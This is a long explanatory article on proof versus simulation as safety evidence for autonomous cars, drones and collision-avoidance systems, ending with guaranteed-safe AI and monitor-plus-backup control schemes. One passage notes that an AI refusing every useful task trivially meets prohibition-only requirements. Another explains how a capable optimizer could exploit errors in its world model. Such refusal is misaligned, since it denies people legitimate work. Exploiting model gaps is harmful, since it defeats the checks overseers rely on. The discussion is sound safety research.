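The total is very close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but their figure assumes a constant failure rate and no deaths in all those miles. Waymo considers its mileage too small so far for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it partly fills this gap with simulation. In a reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software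 avoids the fatal mistakes people make. The reconstruction can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make, because the sample contains only crashes that happened with human drivers.

Waymo's road figures also combine many software releases. Waymo notes that dividing the miles among them would leave too few for firm conclusions, and that recent miles count most in the combined figures because the fleet has grown. By the 3/n rule, a single release would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that its rate is below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. A fleet that covers millions of miles a week could do this within weeks if the software stayed the same. But the decision to release comes before those miles are driven, so it has to rest on simulation, closed-course tests and the record of earlier versions.

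Independent researchers have confirmed the overall direction of the results. For the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the crash reports that companies must file with the US government. They judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found that Waymo's rate of such crashes from 2021 to 2024 was 68% below that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles, over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's rate was higher than human drivers' in only one of the four cities, Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

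Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Other operators of driverless cars publish little or no mileage data, and no national rule in the United States requires them to, so outsiders can count their crashes but can't tell how many miles the cars drove.

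## What does a proof establish that simulation cannot?

With enough runs, engineers can show that a system rarely fails in a simulator, but they can show that it never fails only if there are few enough possible situations to run them all. A proof can rule out failure in a model with infinitely many situations, provided that its assumptions hold.

### Every state, for any length of time

The proof about the braking car covers every distance from the obstacle, because each of its steps is an inequality that holds for a whole range of distances. Each simulation run tests only one distance, so a car that passes at 43.71 metres and at 43.72 metres could in principle still fail somewhere in between. That would be surprising for a simple controller, but less so for a neural network, which can respond differently in many small regions of its input space. The proof applies only to what the model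 includes, so if the model has no bends in the road, the proof doesn't cover them.

Every simulated run also has to stop. Suppose an aircraft's position estimate drifts by 1 millimetre per second. In a 30-second run the error reaches only 3 centimetres, and the aircraft passes the test. After 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours, the error is 8 metres, which is Boeing's limit for the distance from the centre line. No number of 30-second runs that start with a fresh estimate would reveal this. An engineer looking for an invariant would notice the problem at once, because an error at any proposed bound exceeds that bound one step later. But a guarantee for unlimited time needs assumptions that hold for unlimited time, and an assumption about braking may stop holding as the brakes wear out.

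### Choices that nobody can put a probability on

To simulate an encounter between two aircraft, engineers have to decide how often the other pilot climbs, descends or turns. A proof can cover every choice the pilot might make without assuming these frequencies.

Suppose the other pilot chooses every 5 seconds whether to climb, descend or stay level, and the encounter lasts 40 seconds. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible sequences. If only one leads to a collision and the simulator picks all options equally often, the collision rate is 1 in 6,561. Real pilots may fly that sequence far more or far less often, so this is not a reliable estimate of the real collision rate. Watson and colleagues note that statistical simulation doesn't suit models that leave such choices open.

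In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) proved guarantees for encounters between aircraft. ACAS X is a US Federal Aviation Administration system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Earlier proofs about it assumed that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed. Cleaveland and colleagues instead treat the encounter as a game between two independent players. Depending on the model, the other aircraft may change its vertical speed or its horizontal direction, even in ways that make a collision more likely. They proved conditions under which the pilot always has a manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft more than 500 feet apart horizontally or 100 feet vertically. Some of these guarantees have no time limit.

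The other aircraft still has to obey limits on its acceleration, because no strategy works against an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable. Planning for the worst possible pilot can also rule out positions that would be safe with any ordinary pilot.

### New components and written conditions

If a car passes a million simulated runs and its manufacturer then replaces the distance sensor, those runs tested the car only with the old sensor. The proof about the braking car refers to the sensor only through its contract, so the rest of the proof still holds for any replacement that meets the contract. Researchers can also transfer a proof when they change the description of a system. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) does this for ACAS X, transferring a safety theorem from one formula for the safe positions to another.

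Someone still has to show that the new component meets the contract, and nobody has done this for a network like TaxiNet. Two sensors can also differ in ways that the contract doesn't cover. If the new sensor interferes with the car's radio, the proof about the model remains valid, but the car may not be safe.

A theorem prover accepts a proof only if the theorem includes every condition that the proof uses, so anyone who doubts the result has a list of conditions to check. A simulation's results depend on conditions too, but these are spread across the simulator's code and settings, where users can easily overlook them. However, the theorem's list is complete only for the model of the system, and the real system may depend on conditions that the model leaves out.

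### What simulation gives and a proof does not

Simulation provides evidence about parts that nobody can describe mathematically, such as TaxiNet. It can also reveal dangers that nobody thought of. Simulations by Fremont and colleagues showed that TaxiNet had trouble with the aircraft's shadow, and the researchers didn't need to suspect this beforehand. A proof attempt can only produce counterexamples that involve quantities in its model, and the models of the taxiing aircraft don't include the sun. A simulator is also limited to what its programmers put in, but they can include the sun without knowing that it matters.

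A proof that doesn't include probabilities can't give a failure rate. A verifier might report 10,000 unsafe regions that a car never enters in practice, or a single region that it enters every day. Engineers choosing between two imperfect systems need to know how often each one fails, which requires data about real situations.

Simulation also gives results sooner. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that one ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and presents a method that automates part of that work.

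### Networks that steer aircraft into a collision

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, can command a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn. Its rules originally filled a very large table, which researchers compressed by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks. These networks became a popular test case for verification tools. Most studies, however, checked only single outputs, such as whether a network commands a turn when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

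Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop. They made the conditions as favourable as possible, with perfect sensors, instant obedience to every command, constant speeds and another aircraft that flies straight. They also rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a program can run the networks on all the relevant ones. It works backwards from the collisions:

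1. It divides all possible collisions into 1,267,200 cells. A collision means that the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart.
2. For each cell, it calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. It runs the networks on these earlier states and keeps only those in which they would have issued the command that leads to the cell.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no states are left, or until it reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart. Encounters begin at this distance, so the program has then found a complete path to a collision.

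The search usually found a collision in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one, the aircraft was already leaving the other's path when the system turned it back into it. In another, the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the other aircraft passed directly behind, and the angle to it jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

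They then ran 150 million random simulations for aircraft that stay at the same altitude, and another 150 million for aircraft whose altitudes converge:

| | Same altitude | Converging altitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest speed of the aircraft under control in a simulated collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Speed in a collision found by the backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

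Random simulation could have shown that the system is unsafe. When the aircraft fly at the same altitude, about one run in 88,000 ends in a collision, so about 264,000 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. When their altitudes converge, the same chance requires about 64 million runs. But all the simulated collisions involved a slow aircraft, so an engineer might have wrongly concluded that the system is safe above 500 feet per second.

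The simulations used plain random sampling over the whole operating range. A search program that learns from near misses might have found the faster collisions too. Unlike the backward search, the simulations also show that these collisions are very rare when all speeds and directions are equally likely.

For speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the backward search found no path to a collision. The search covered 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes, and its result amounts to a proof that no such path exists. The proof applies only to networks with the rounding step, and the search checks for collisions only once per second.

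An earlier evaluation simulated 1.5 million encounters with realistic manoeuvres and sensor errors, and estimated the probability of a near-collision at about 1 in 10,000. That figure is more relevant to real traffic, but it doesn't show whether the sensors or the networks were at fault. The collisions Bak and Tran found happened with perfect sensors, so the fault must be in the system itself.

### Checking the ACAS X table

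The version of ACAS X for large aircraft chooses its advice from a table of scores that is too large to verify directly. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) instead defined a region of positions and speeds for each piece of advice and proved that following the advice there prevents a near-collision. They then compared these regions with the table. For the proofs, they assumed that the other aircraft flies straight and that the pilot obeys within a set time.

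The ACAS X table stores scores for 648 billion combinations of position, speed and previous advice. Checking them took about eight days on 480 processor cores. The first comparison required each piece of advice to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever. About 15 billion of the 196 billion states examined failed this test, although other advice would have been safe. Many of these failures are harmless, because ACAS X avoids alarming pilots early and can strengthen its advice later. The researchers therefore proved a second set of regions safe, allowing for one later correction. Between 32 million and 899 million states failed this test, depending on how quickly the pilot reacts and how hard the aircraft accelerates.

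One failure from the first comparison can be worked out by hand. Two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second, so they will meet in 20 seconds. The second aircraft is 600 feet higher than the first and descending at 25 feet per second, so by then it will be 100 feet above the first aircraft's present altitude. The first aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second. If it continues, it will rise 660 feet and pass 560 feet above the second. ACAS X tells its pilot not to climb. If the pilot levels off at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, the aircraft rises only another 68 feet, and the two pass within about 32 feet of each other.

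The ACAS X team had independently found this fault in simulated tests and was already correcting it. The proof mainly helped here by sorting through the whole table. It also identified cases that no later advice can fix. In one, a pilot descending at 2,000 feet per minute is told to keep descending. The strongest descent ACAS X can request, 2,500 feet per minute, isn't enough to avoid the other aircraft, but an instruction to climb would have avoided it. The researchers turned such cases into short simulated encounters for the designers to test.

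Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. ACAS X interpolates between the stored states, and nobody checked the interpolated values. Bak and Tran ran their networks on far fewer inputs, but their result for the restricted speeds is a proof because the rounding step ensures that the networks never receive any others. A finite number of runs can therefore be a proof if the system is designed so that those runs cover every input it can receive.

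### A network with no crashes in 1,000 runs

For a 2025 conference, researchers set a challenge to verify a self-driving car on a highway, and supplied a written specification, a simulator called highway-env and trained networks. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) first proves a theorem about a self-driving car that shares a single lane with one other car. The other car may brake or accelerate at any moment, within limits. If the controller's commands stay inside a control envelope, the cars never collide, however long the trip.

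When the researchers tried to apply the theorem to the supplied networks, they found that the simulator didn't match the specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's default configuration, it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. If the car is driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car speeds up.

They therefore trained a network of their own with the commands from the specification. It drove flawlessly in the simulator's ordinary traffic. A verifier still found about 14,900 regions in which its command was outside the envelope. The simulator's drivers hardly ever brake hard, so the network had not learned to expect it. The researchers then trained a smaller network in traffic with frequent emergency braking. For each unsafe region, they also simulated an example to see whether it led to a crash:

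| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Time to map the unsafe regions | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Unsafe regions | about 14,900 | 11,059 |
| Crashes from these regions in ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes from these regions when the car in front brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Crashes in 1,000 random runs when the car in front brakes hard | 996 | 0 |

Simulation could easily have shown that the first network was unsafe if someone had thought to test hard braking by the car in front while the brakes of the car it controlled worked at the lowest permitted strength. The controlled car crashed in 99.6% of random runs under those conditions.

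The second network had no crashes in 1,000 random runs, which limits its crash rate to about 0.3% for starting positions of the kind sampled. The thousands of crashes began in positions that the random runs had missed. Simulation confirmed these crashes, but the starting positions came from the verifier. Without those positions, engineers would have needed many more runs or a good search program to find them.

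In 181 examples in ordinary traffic and 40 with hard braking, the car crashed even if it made an emergency stop, which the researchers' theorem rules out. The cause was the simulator, which moves the cars in small time steps and treats their speed as constant during each step. Suppose a car brakes from 20 m/s at 5 m/s², and so needs 40 metres to stop. With ten steps per second, the simulated stopping distance is 41 metres, and with 100 steps per second it is 40.1 metres. If an obstacle is 40.5 metres away, the car hits it in the coarser simulation but not in the finer one. The false crashes disappeared when the researchers used smaller steps, but nearly all of the crashes caused by the network remained.

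More runs with the same time step would only have repeated this error. The simulation's disagreement with the proof revealed it, although engineers can't tell from a disagreement alone which of the two is wrong. Prebet and colleagues relied on the written specification and assumed that their model was correct. They acknowledge that in other projects the model could be wrong.

### Every environment within stated bounds

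*Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a drone's fixed mission rules are safe in every environment within bounds the engineer sets, such as the size of the airspace and the largest number of obstacles and no-fly zones. The model also includes the drone's step-by-step movement, its battery and its altitude limits. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions, looks for an environment in which the mission fails. It returns either such an environment, with the drone's path through it, or a proof that none exists within the bounds.

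Random tests can easily miss a rare failure, even in a small airspace. Suppose the airspace consists of 20 × 20 × 10 cells, and three of them contain obstacles. There are about 10.7 billion ways to place the obstacles. If only one of these placements traps the drone, a million random tests have about a 1 in 10,700 chance of including it. Trying every placement would also settle the question, but it would take 10.7 billion runs, and a fourth obstacle would multiply that number by about a thousand. The solver can rule out large groups of placements in a single logical step, though the time this saves depends on the problem, and solvers can also become very slow.

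Random tests can still find common faults with little effort. The proof holds only within its bounds, so a fourth obstacle, or a gust of wind that the model doesn't include, requires a new analysis.

### What certifiers accept

In civil aviation, the software standard DO-178C, issued in late 2011, has a supplement, DO-333, that covers formal methods such as proof. According to NASA, the supplement allows these methods to replace some, but not all, testing.

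Moy, Ledinot and colleagues (2013) report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that Airbus and Dassault Aviation successfully applied formal verification as a cost-effective alternative to testing. Airbus, for example, uses formal tools to calculate the longest time a program can take and the most memory its stack can need, whereas testing can only show the highest values that occurred during the tests. In *DO 333 case studies*, Cofer and Miller illustrate three kinds of formal method on a flight guidance system, focusing on the evidence that could satisfy the standard's objectives.

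A developer who replaces tests with proofs has to supply additional evidence. Military Embedded Systems, a trade publication, describes the requirements for SPARK, a programming language whose contracts a tool can check by proof. If developers use these proofs instead of unit tests, which check small pieces of code one at a time, DO-333 adds four objectives, which they can meet with a combination of proofs and reviews. They still run integration tests on the assembled program. Those tests are still useful because a proof about source code doesn't cover errors introduced when a compiler translates it for the aircraft's computer.

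DO-333 doesn't help with a perception network like TaxiNet, because developers have no proof to replace the tests. Networks with a few numerical inputs are more promising. Bak and Tran suggest that adding a rounding step could make such networks attractive for certification, because the network then behaves like a large lookup table that a program can check entry by entry. Rounding usually reduces performance slightly.

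Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong writes in the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026) that the aviation industry is learning how to certify intelligent machines but hasn't decided how much authority to give them. Yi proposes that regulators ask, among other things, what evidence supports confidence in a system within a defined domain, and whether its permission remains valid when the weather, the data or the software changes. Yi doesn't specify whether that evidence should come from proofs or tests.

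The safety case in the draft of the 2026 UN regulations for automated road vehicles can include both proof and simulation. A manufacturer could use a proof to argue that its car keeps a safe distance from other vehicles, and simulation and road tests to argue that its cameras detect them.

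## What is left of the guarantee when an assumption is false?

A conditional guarantee has the form "if A holds, then P holds". If A is false, the statement is still true, but we can't conclude anything about P from it. The system may be safe or unsafe, and the proof puts no limit on how severe a failure could be.

The proof about the braking car, for example, assumes that every reading is within 2 metres of the true distance. Suppose that readings can in fact be wrong by 5 metres. If they are all too short, the car brakes early and stops safely. If they are too long, the controller can receive a reading just above 44 metres when the car is just over 39 metres from the obstacle. It doesn't brake, and the car covers another 2 metres before the next reading. Braking may therefore begin with just over 37 metres left, although the car needs 40. Its speed when it hits the obstacle can be up to:

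√(20² − 2 × 5 × 37) = √30 ≈ 5.5 m/s.

This figure comes from the equations of motion, not from the safety theorem. The same calculation gives very different results for other violations. In each row, all the other assumptions hold:

| What happens instead of what the proof assumes | Distance left when braking starts | Highest impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| Readings are wrong by up to 2.1 m | 39.9 m | 1.0 m/s |
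| One reading is missing | 38 m | 4.5 m/s |
| Readings are wrong by up to 5 m | 37 m | 5.5 m/s |
| The brakes slow the car by only 4 m/s² | 40 m | 8.9 m/s |
| The brakes slow the car by only 1 m/s², on ice | 40 m | 17.9 m/s |
| The sensor never detects the obstacle | The car doesn't brake | 20 m/s |

An engineer who learns only that some assumption is false can't tell a light bump from a crash at full speed.

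The weakest assumption for the taxiing aircraft is more informative when it is false, because a camera and network that violate it have at least one unsafe run in the model. The violation does not show how often such a run occurs.

### Empty guarantees

A guarantee is empty if nothing can satisfy its assumptions. Suppose an engineer adds an assumption to the braking proof that the sensor never reports more than 30 metres. The proof already assumes that the car is more than 40 metres from the obstacle at the first reading, and that readings are accurate to 2 metres. The first reading would have to be above 38 metres and at most 30, so no run meets all the assumptions. A theorem prover would then accept a proof that the car never hits the obstacle and also a proof that it always does.

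Engineers can test for this in several ways:

- They can ask a solver for one complete run in which every assumption holds. If the solver proves that there is none, the guarantee is empty. Li and colleagues rule this out by requiring every assumption to be satisfiable.
- They can try to prove the opposite of P from the same assumptions. If both proofs succeed, no run satisfies the assumptions.
- They can damage the system on purpose and repeat the proof, which is called negative testing. If the car still provably stops after someone has deleted the braking command, the proof can't depend on the brakes.

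A programming mistake can also make a check empty. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found two examples in projects to verify programs that run on several computers and share data. One check was meant to confirm that anyone who could see a post about a new photo could also see the photo. Instead, it looked for the post again, and it ran only if the post was there, so it always succeeded. In another project, a build tool reported that the program had passed verification if the prover crashed. Fonseca and colleagues recommend giving such tools deliberately false statements to see whether they reject them.

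Safety properties can be too easy to satisfy even when the assumptions are reasonable. For example, a car that never moves will never hit an obstacle. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, points out that an AI system that refuses every useful task similarly meets any requirement that only forbids things. The remedy is a second requirement that lists behaviour the system must be capable of, which for the car could be a complete drive to a destination.

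### Guarantees that degrade gradually

Engineers can also work out in advance what a violation costs. Let ε be the largest error in the car's readings, where ε is between 2 and 42 metres. Braking then starts with at least 42 − ε metres left, and the impact speed is at most:

√(10(ε − 2)) m/s.

This is a separate guarantee for each value of ε. Every extra metre of error leaves the car one metre less in which to stop. The impact speed rises steeply at first, and an extra 10 centimetres of error allows an impact at 1 m/s. The impact energy grows in proportion to the violation, by 2.5% of the car's kinetic energy at 20 m/s for each extra metre.

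Some controllers also recover from past errors. The vehicle in the earlier lane example moves back by half its estimated distance from the centre. If it is at position s and the estimate is wrong by e, its new position is (s − e)/2. A single error of e shifts the vehicle by e/2, and this shift halves with each further step. If no error exceeds 2.2 metres, a vehicle that starts in its lane stays within 2.2 metres of the centre, so it goes at most 20 centimetres outside the 4-metre lane.

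Other systems have a valid proof but no tolerance for error. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) describes a robot that can drive towards a wall or stop, but can't reverse. It is provably safe if it always chooses a speed that won't take it to the wall before its next decision. But if the motor can be wrong by 1 centimetre per second, a robot that stops 1 metre from the wall and commands a speed of zero can still creep forward and hit the wall after 100 seconds. Stopping earlier only delays the collision. If the robot can reverse, it can correct the drift, which makes it possible to prove the robot safe despite the motor error.

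Teuber and colleagues found a similar weakness in the cruise-control envelope from the VerSAILLE study. At the edge of the invariant given earlier, where c² = 2Bd, only full braking is safe, so brakes that deliver slightly less than the network commanded take the car outside it. The researchers changed the envelope and proved the new version safe for unlimited time, as long as the errors stay within a stated bound. They then used a tool to generate network code whose rounding errors stay within that bound.

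A guarantee of this kind is still conditional. It requires the error to be at most δ instead of zero, and if the error is larger than δ, the guarantee no longer applies, as in the braking car example.

### How assumptions fail

Assumptions can fail because the world differs from the model. Chapar, one of the systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined, keeps copies of the same data on several servers. Its proof assumed a reliable network, but the program sent its messages by UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate them. The researchers showed that a duplicate of an old message could overwrite newer data, so that a user saw the reply to a request but not the request itself. Chapar's developers answered, correctly, that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes, but the network that the program used does not behave that way.

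An assumption can also be true at release and become false later, even if nobody changes the system. One example is the assumption that operating data follow the same distribution as the test data. TaxiNet's much higher error rate on dark images shows how much can depend on this assumption. That evidence comes from test images rather than from aircraft in service, but repainted markings or a scratched lens could cause a similar change. Li and colleagues point out that some runtime monitors depend on the same assumption. If the data shift, these monitors may become unreliable at the same time as the network.

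Sometimes the proof is correct and its assumptions are true, but it proves the wrong property. IronFleet, another of the systems, includes a program that keeps a shared counter. A user who asks it once to add 1 expects the counter to rise by 1, even if the network delivers the request twice. IronFleet's code detects duplicates, but its specification doesn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues proved that the specification allows a single request to leave the counter at any value. They also wrote a tool that disables random pieces of code. After 18 to 8,015 attempts on average, depending on the function, it produced versions that no longer detected duplicates but still passed verification. IronFleet's developers knew about the gap and did not consider it a bug, but they added a comment to the code to make the gap clear.

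The fourth kind of failure comes from the computer's arithmetic. Most proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after every operation. A computer that keeps three digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but it calculates 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Real computers keep many more digits, but the order of additions can still change the result, and that order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

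Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact output and still fail to bound the output of the same network once deployed. They tested eight verifiers on networks deliberately altered to behave differently in different computing environments, and none was sound for the deployed networks. They conclude that verification should target the network as it runs. Doing so is easiest if the computer always performs the operations in the same order, because the verifier can then follow that order.

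The danger appears to be much smaller for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a verified program that certifies that no change to an image within a set limit will alter a network's answer. For three ordinary image classifiers, he found false certificates only for changes of at most about two millionths. At the usual limits for these networks, between 0.14 and 0.3, his search found none for the test images. After he altered the networks' weights to enlarge the rounding errors, it found false certificates at the usual limits too, for between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certified images. The altered networks were almost as accurate as the originals, so an accuracy test would probably not have revealed the change.

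*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level (2025)* is more pessimistic, describing rounding differences as large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that verifiers produce. Whether rounding invalidates a particular proof depends on how narrowly the network passes its check. Rounding is the easiest of the four problems to solve mathematically, because the size of the error can be calculated in advance. Murray added a bound on the rounding error to the check, which then rejected every certificate he knew to be false and still took only milliseconds per image. For the braking car, a standard 32-bit number stores a distance of 44 metres to within about 2 micrometres. A slightly higher braking threshold would cover that error, but no comparable calculation can bound the effect of a scratched lens or a missing requirement.

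### How proved software performs

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in Chapar, IronFleet and a third system, Verdi. All three are research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved program to the network and the operating system | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
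| Specifications | 2 |
| Proved protocols | 0 |

Many of the bugs were serious. Verdi, for example, assumed that the operating system always delivers a user's request in one piece. When a request arrived in several pieces, the server crashed.

The zero in the last row is impressive because these protocols are known to be hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found protocol bugs in all four, 12 in total. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. They attribute the good record of the proved parts to redundancy, since a proved part can fail to meet its specification only if the code contains a mistake and another mistake in the specification or tools happens to hide it.

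They knew of only one earlier study of this kind, which tested 11 C compilers with randomly generated programs. The testers found bugs in all 11 and reported more than 300 in total. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose core has a machine-checked proof. It had six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in a part that the proof did not cover. Its developers then extended the proof to more of that part. By early 2011, the testers had used about six years of processor time on the new version and found no wrong code, which was not true of any other compiler they tested. The testers also found that CompCert's description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. Another program happened to catch the resulting errors.

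A proved controller will probably do what its proof says, so engineers should concentrate their tests on its connections to sensors, brakes and other software. The bugs in the table correspond to missing messages, late readings and wrong units in a physical system. In the three systems, a set of tests aimed mostly at such connections could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

The record of proved software is good evidence for trusting a proved controller, but weak evidence for trusting the whole vehicle. The parts that contained the bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code, while the unproved part of a taxiing aircraft includes a neural network that can have millions of parameters, and everything its camera might see. Software developers can also often make a false assumption true. Chapar's developers could add code that resends lost messages, whereas a carmaker can't make a slippery road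 less slippery.

### Can the approach extend to very capable AI?

In *Towards guaranteed safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues proposed using such proofs much more ambitiously, to give powerful AI systems mathematical guarantees about their effects on the world. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the necessary parts: a world model, a specification of what is acceptable, and a proof certificate. A computer can efficiently check the certificate, which shows that the AI's controller meets the specification in the world model. In assume-guarantee terms, the world model is the assumption, and no other component can discharge it.

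Critics object that nobody can model the world well enough. An AI system that advises officials or designs molecules would act through human decisions, markets and biology, and no equations describe these as well as equations describe a braking car.

Errors in the world model could be more dangerous when the AI is more capable. Suppose the model wrongly classifies one plan in a million as safe. A system that compares ten plans will almost never encounter such an error, but one that compares ten million will encounter about ten, and it may choose one of those plans if ignoring a danger makes it look cheaper or faster.

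Supporters can reply that a world model can be inexact as long as it is an abstraction, meaning that it allows everything the real world might do. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, wants models that can combine probabilities with uncertainty that can't be quantified. But a very cautious model may make every useful action look unsafe. For example, if the model allows people to react to advice in any way at all, no system that gives advice can be proved harmless.

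Another reply is to restrict the AI to a task that engineers can model, such as balancing an electricity grid. This is much more plausible, and close to what the successful proofs about cars and aircraft do. But it adds the assumption that the AI can affect the world only through the grid controls. Gopinath notes that a response that is harmless as advice can have serious consequences when it directly triggers a payment or changes a database. A proof for one set of permissions therefore doesn't carry over to another.

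Ammann also proposes checking during operation whether observations still fit the model, and combining the main controller with a monitor and a backup controller. This helps if the mismatch becomes visible while there is still time to act, but it would not help against harm that appears only months later.

The best-known attempt to put the idea into practice is ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that check such guarantees. The programme has since changed course:

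- In November 2025, it stopped its work on specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that many of the necessary abilities would soon exist anyway. The £18 million for this work went to tools for modelling and proof.
- It later cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, and made cybersecurity its main application. Existing projects could continue to their planned end.
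- Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026 describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The change does not prove the critics right, because none of these reasons is that modelling the physical world had failed. But the argument for the new focus supports part of their case. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, describes attacks that work purely through software as a bounded problem that can in principle be fully described. It explicitly excludes attacks that deceive people, tamper with suppliers or exploit physical effects of the hardware. Proof has also worked in this area. Ammann cites a DARPA programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, including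 a manned helicopter. This strongly supports proving software secure, but it doesn't show that anyone can model how a society will respond to a very capable AI.

### When AI writes the proofs

Proofs about software used to take a great deal of labor. According to ARIA, verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or less than one line per person per day. CompCert took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

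AI systems now write such proofs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level (2026)* describes how researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. Its core has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million, or 240 per line of code. The proof covers the bytes that the processor executes, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. ARIA also cites a 2025 benchmark in which general-purpose language models had to write programs with proofs for 12,504 specifications. They succeeded in 82% of the tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third.

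A small checking program examines every step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step is wrong, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it or read all 1.6 million lines. People still have to read the theorem and its assumptions. On the rounding problem, AI wrote the formal proofs under Murray's direction, and he checked the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems. His experiments used a separate program that has no proof, so users also have to trust that it matches the theory.

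Making proofs easier to produce would help most where engineers have to repeat them. If a carmaker changes its controller every week, an AI system could update the proof each time. It could also prove many versions of a guarantee, such as for sensor errors of 2, 3 and 5 metres, to show how quickly safety degrades. Negative testing would become easier too, because each damaged version of the system needs a new proof attempt.

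Work on a proof can reveal a false assumption. The xv6 project found 11 bugs in the operating system and another in the mathematical description of the processor that the proof relied on. But such a mistake can also make the assumptions contradict each other, and then anything can be proved from them, so the guarantee is empty. An AI system that tries thousands of ways to prove a result may find one that uses the contradiction, so testing for empty guarantees becomes more important as people read fewer of the proofs.

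Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proofs become easier to produce. ARIA acknowledges that a specification can be incomplete and that assumptions can fail in use, so it pays a separate team to attack software that other teams have proved secure. The equivalent for the braking car is to measure the sensor's errors and the road's grip, which a proof cannot establish.

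## How can the assumptions be checked by testing and during operation?

A proof shows that the system is safe if the assumption holds, but evidence that it holds has to come from data. Engineers can collect these data before release or while the system is running.

### Testing a contract with samples

To test a perception contract, engineers take images with known true states and count how often the network's estimate is outside the allowed set. Suppose they find no violations in 3,000 independent images. By the 3/n rule, they can claim with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most 0.1% per image. At ten images a second, this still allows a violation about every 100 seconds. For a one-minute drive of 600 images, the probability of at least one violation could be as high as 60%, if no drive has more than one. To lower that 60% bound to 0.1%, the engineers would need 1.8 million independent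 images without a violation.

Successive images from one drive are not independent, and 3,000 of them cover only five minutes in the same weather. Engineers can therefore count drives instead of images. If 3,000 independent one-minute drives contain no violation, engineers can claim that at most 0.1% of such drives contain one, no matter how the errors cluster within a drive.

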